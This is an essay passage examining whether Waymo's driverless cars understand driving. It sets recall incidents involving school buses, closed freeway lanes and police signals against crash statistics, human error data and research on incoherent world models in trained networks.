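Suppose a road has two lanes in one direction. Cones close the right lane for roadworks, and a crash has just blocked the left one. A police officer waves traffic through the closed lane. The officer's signal contradicts the cones, but most people would drive through slowly without giving it much thought.

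A car could also get past the cones and the officer by following the vehicle in front, but it would only be imitating the right behaviour, and might be stuck or dangerous at the head of the queue. To have a driver's concepts, it would need something like the idea of temporary authority. The cones and the officer both convey a decision about who may use the road, and the officer's decision overrides the cones. A tester could check for this idea by changing one detail at a time, as researchers did with stones on a Go board. The right action changes if the person waving is a pedestrian greeting a friend, or if the officer is facing a different line of cars, but not if there are twice as many cones.

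A subtler part of the concept is knowing, as a person does, that an order to stop still holds when a truck blocks the view of whoever gave it. A crash on 8 May 2026 illustrates this. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes Waymo's filing, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when one of the officers directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer.

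The car's explanation would have to match what it does. If it records "officer waved" as its reason for entering the closed lane, it should stay out of the lane when the officer raises a palm instead. Otherwise, the recorded reason is no better than the false reports of atari from LoGos, a language model that plays Go.

Adaptation means coping when the scene takes a different form. California's highway police sometimes slow a whole freeway with a "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he met, soon after moving to the state. He still slowed down and stayed behind, because an officer swerving in front of him probably didn't want to be passed. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass the patrol cars in a traffic break. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo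 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so.

Hogan's confusion also shows the remaining two requirements for human-like understanding: awareness of one's limits and learning from few cases. He noticed that he didn't know what was happening, so he became more careful. After one traffic break, he recognized the next one. At the closed lane, an unsure driver can lower the window and ask the officer. A Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker, but only if its software marks the scene as doubtful.

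### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%. This percentage is much less certain because it implies that Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes. Both comparisons count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

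The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion from an earlier and smaller record. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes that a person would never report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes causing injury, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, though the cars had driven relatively little there.

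Neither study provides much evidence about rare situations. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page specified that its human benchmark was for surface streets, so the comparison may be a poor guide to freeways. The software also keeps changing. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an older version drove. A fault that appeared around school buses in 2025 illustrates his concern.

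### School buses and closed lanes

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had folded away. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software would sometimes classify a car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking it, and the car would drive off to make room.

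Not obstructing a bus is a sensible aim, but a person with that aim would still wait, because she would know that everyone must stay stopped for this bus. More time to calculate would not have helped the cars, since they had often stopped correctly before they moved off.

Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called an incident that September an "edge case". But police or school authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour in less than two months. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, and no collisions had occurred. The violations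 continued, and on 9 November 2026 the regulator began to review whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

This fits the definition of a gap. "Stopped school buses with their signals on" is a short description that covers many separate errors, and more errors of the same kind occurred after a repair. The incidents may not all have had the same cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal crash investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on the morning of 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no,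 and the car drove past the bus.

The car had stopped and asked for help, as a cautious person might, and a human gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car and the remote worker failed together, so it would be wrong to count this simply as another software error. But a driver at the scene could have answered the car's question by looking at the bus.

Handling closed freeway lanes is a second gap, with even clearer evidence. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: a car either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car could have recognised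 the roadworks and still treated them as the lesser danger, much as a Go player can read a sequence correctly and misjudge which result is better.

In June Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when entering them. It also enabled remote workers to help more. Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing three cars that had entered roadworks on US Route 101 on 5 November and the traffic break the next day. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them. At the end of November Rivers reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes and did not yet have a permanent fix.

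None of those 11 incidents caused a collision or injury, according to Waymo. That is somewhat reassuring, but 11 is a small sample. If each entry into a closed lane had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries.

The evidence for other gaps is weaker. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes slowing without stopping as a defect in how the cars respond to floods on faster roads. This suggests a systematic error, although the filing details only this event. Waymo's interim repair was to keep cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, so the company knew where its software was unreliable. The May crash at the intersection is only a possible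 gap, since a single collision can't show that the error recurs. Waymo finished updating the cars to address it on 6 November.

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which would have removed almost nine-tenths of its kinetic energy. Waymo says an attentive human would have hit the child harder. This may be true, but a careful person might not have been driving at 17 mph there. According to NHTSA (2026), there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Someone who understands what happens outside a school in the morning would see all of these as reasons to expect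 a child to run out.

### What people get wrong on the road

Human drivers cause far more harm in total, mostly in situations they understand. In 2023, 40,901 people died on American roads, according to the regulator. Crashes with a drunk driver accounted for about 30% of the deaths, speeding for 29% and distraction for 8%, with some crashes counted more than once. The distraction figure is probably too low, because drivers can hide it and blood tests can't detect it.

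For the regulator's most detailed study of causes, the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, investigators examined more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They assigned the last critical failure before the crash to the driver in 94% of cases. Advocates of driverless cars often cite this number as the share of crashes that human error causes. But according to the IEEE Spectrum article, the regulator warned against that reading, because bad lighting or road design may have contributed earlier.

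Of the failures assigned to drivers, 41% were recognition errors, such as distraction or not looking properly, and 33% were decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Poor control of the car made up 11%, and falling asleep or otherwise ceasing to drive 7%.

Most of these are lapses. A drunk driver who goes through a red light usually knows what the light means and would have stopped if sober. Someone reading a message at the wheel knows that the car ahead may brake. The survey's largest category, inadequate surveillance, made up about a fifth of the failures assigned to drivers, and it includes people who looked in the right direction but did not see what was there. For example, a driver may check a junction, pull out in front of a motorcycle and sincerely report that the road was empty.

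Looking without seeing is more like a gap than drunkenness is, because it recurs in situations that are easy to describe and the driver feels no doubt. A second, slower look usually corrects it, so by the test of thinking time the gap is in her first glance rather than in the driver as a whole, though she often has no time for a second look.

People also have real gaps. Braking distance on a given surface grows with the square of speed:

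$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here *v* is the speed, *μ* measures the grip of the tyres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Going from 30 to 40 mph raises the speed by a third and the braking distance by 78%. A driver who expects the distance to rise by a third will leave too little room, however alert she is. In the survey, false assumptions about what another driver would do and misjudgements of gaps or speeds together made up about 8% of the failures assigned to drivers. Some of these must have been slips, so the figures don't show how many crashes come from gaps in understanding, though they suggest that lapses are the larger problem.

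School buses allow a more direct comparison. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, estimated that Waymo's record of violations around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and Waymo maintained that its cars did better than people. Koopman also reports that only 2% of human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffended. One penalty seems to be enough for most people, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing buses after a repair. But the 2% figure makes people look better than they are, because each driver may meet only a few buses with cameras in a year, while thousands of Waymo cars share the same software and meet far more.

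### Good directions from an impossible map

Crash rates and violations don't show what a system has learned about the world it moves in. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined this more directly in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks of the kind used for language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks never saw a map, but when they generated new directions, nearly every turn they proposed was possible on the real streets.

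The researchers then tested whether the networks had formed a consistent map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible for both. If two routes end at different intersections, some continuation should be possible from one and not the other. Networks trained on realistic routes did badly on both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best matched one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions and some passing over other streets.

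This made little difference until something forced the taxi off its route. Replacing about 1% of the turns with other legal ones cut the share of trips that the network completed correctly from nearly all to about two-thirds. A person with a sound mental map of Manhattan would find another way. Networks trained on random routes handled detours far better than networks trained on sensible trips, presumably because the random routes covered more combinations of streets. KataGo's training games similarly lacked variety.

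In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what such a network carries over to a new task. They trained one to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately, and then trained it further to predict the forces on them. Someone who had grasped Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits would have used it to work out the forces. The network's predictions instead fitted a meaningless formula, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, a network trained further to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its board still matched those on the real one. It had apparently kept what it needed for its original task of predicting the next move.

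The experiments show that a network can get almost perfect results on ordinary trips and still have an incoherent picture of the road. They don't show that Waymo's software has this problem, because none of these networks drives a car and Waymo gives its cars detailed maps. They also suggest a better test than counting ordinary miles, which is to close a street, move the cones or change the officer's signal and see whether the car's behaviour still makes sense.

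### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

Driverless cars, like Go programs, do very well in common situations and fail in some that are rare in their training. In both cases, developers have fixed a known failure and then seen a variation of it. KataGo learned to defend one kind of ring but lost another kind, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after an update meant to stop them. All copies run the same software, so they share its gaps. Seven Waymo cars entered the closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day. Human drivers make mistakes too, but it would be surprising if seven of them independently entered the same closed lanes.

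Go has perfect play in principle, but driving has no such standard to measure against. A driver must balance safety against speed, comfort and consideration for others, and reasonable people weigh these differently. Even with a single goal, such as avoiding injuries, the best action depends on what other people will do next. Nobody could write a program that computes perfect driving, so researchers compare self-driving cars with human averages or with a model of an attentive driver. A car can beat either standard and still drive far less well than is possible.

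Most other drivers want to avoid a crash as much as the car's passengers do, and will often brake or swerve to make up for the car's mistakes. KataGo's adversary instead steered every game towards the position that KataGo misjudged. Exploitability, which measures the loss to the best possible opponent, is therefore too harsh a standard for ordinary traffic. It would be the right standard if people set out to trick the cars, for instance by imitating an officer's signals to send one into a closed street.

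For everyday driving, it makes more sense to count harm on average. Suppose a car causes 18% as many injuries as people do in ordinary traffic, but ten times as many in one rare class of situations. If that class accounts for a share *q* of all the injuries that human drivers cause, the car causes fewer injuries overall as long as

$$0.18\,(1-q) + 10\,q < 1$$

which holds when *q* is below about 8%. Crashes at stopped school buses are surely a much smaller share than that. A car could therefore have a serious gap around school buses and still save many people from injury. The numbers are only an illustration, because Koopman's tenfold estimate concerned violations, not injuries.

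An average does not show who bears the risk. Safer ordinary driving protects mainly passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, while the gaps endanger children getting off buses and crews repairing roads. These children and crews also rely on drivers behaving as they normally do. A road worker steps into a coned-off lane because she trusts drivers to stay out of it, and a child crosses in front of a bus because the cars have stopped. An error that nobody expects is more dangerous to them than an equally frequent one that people have learned to guard against, whereas a strange move in Go is a problem only for the player who has to answer it.

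Human-like understanding has a value in driving that it lacks in Go, because a car has to be predictable to people, as well as good at predicting them, to be safe among them. A Go program that wins is strong even if no person can follow its methods. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause the driver behind to hit it, even if it avoids every object in front of it. IEEE Spectrum describes such "phantom braking" in the cars of many manufacturers, including cars that need a human driver.

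### Whether the safer driver understands less

The case that the cars understand driving starts with how many fewer injury crashes they have than human drivers. A driver can't avoid four-fifths of injury crashes over hundreds of millions of miles by luck or by memorising streets. The cars must predict fairly well what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do, since many crashes begin with someone else's mistake. Better attention doesn't seem enough to explain the difference either. In the crash survey, recognition errors and drivers who fell asleep or stopped driving account for less than half of the failures assigned to drivers, so eliminating only those would leave more than half. The comparison is rough, because the survey and Waymo's figures count different kinds of crash two decades apart, but it makes an 82% reduction hard to attribute to alertness alone.

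People who defend self-driving cars can add that human errors seem less strange only because they are familiar. A reader replying to Koopman wrote that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, by speeding, rolling through stop signs or turning without a signal. An observer with no experience of people might find it bizarre that a driver reads a text message at 60 mph even though she knows how much it distracts her.

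The other side can accept the safety figures and deny that they measure understanding. A crash rate depends on both what a driver understands and how reliably she applies it. The human average includes drivers who are impaired, drowsy or inattentive, factors that IIHS's president, David Harkey, mentioned when he described the result. A sober, attentive person might understand the road better than a Waymo car does, even though human drivers crash more on average. To compare understanding, researchers would have to test the cars and alert drivers in the same unusual scenes and see which of them stay behind the patrol car, wait for the hidden officer and handle new variations.

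On present evidence, the sceptics have the better argument about those scenes. A driver who pulls away from a stopped school bus to get out of its way has missed the reason for stopping, and one who enters a coned-off lane at speed has missed what the cones are for. A person who did either while sober and awake would seem not to understand that part of driving, however good the rest of her record was. But that doesn't mean the cars understand less of driving as a whole. Their judgement of ordinary traffic could be better than most people's, and the crash figures are some evidence that it is.

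A gap in understanding also doesn't settle whether the cars should be on the road. Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost her licence. Koopman proposes a similar system of penalty points for driverless cars, which could take them out of service or exclude them from certain conditions. Sataua reports Reimer's view that robotaxis will need to be far safer than people if they are to expand. The reader who answered Koopman would accept some rare failures in exchange for fewer deaths overall. California barred the cars from freeways until Waymo can show that they respond safely to roadworks and emergency vehicles, but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.
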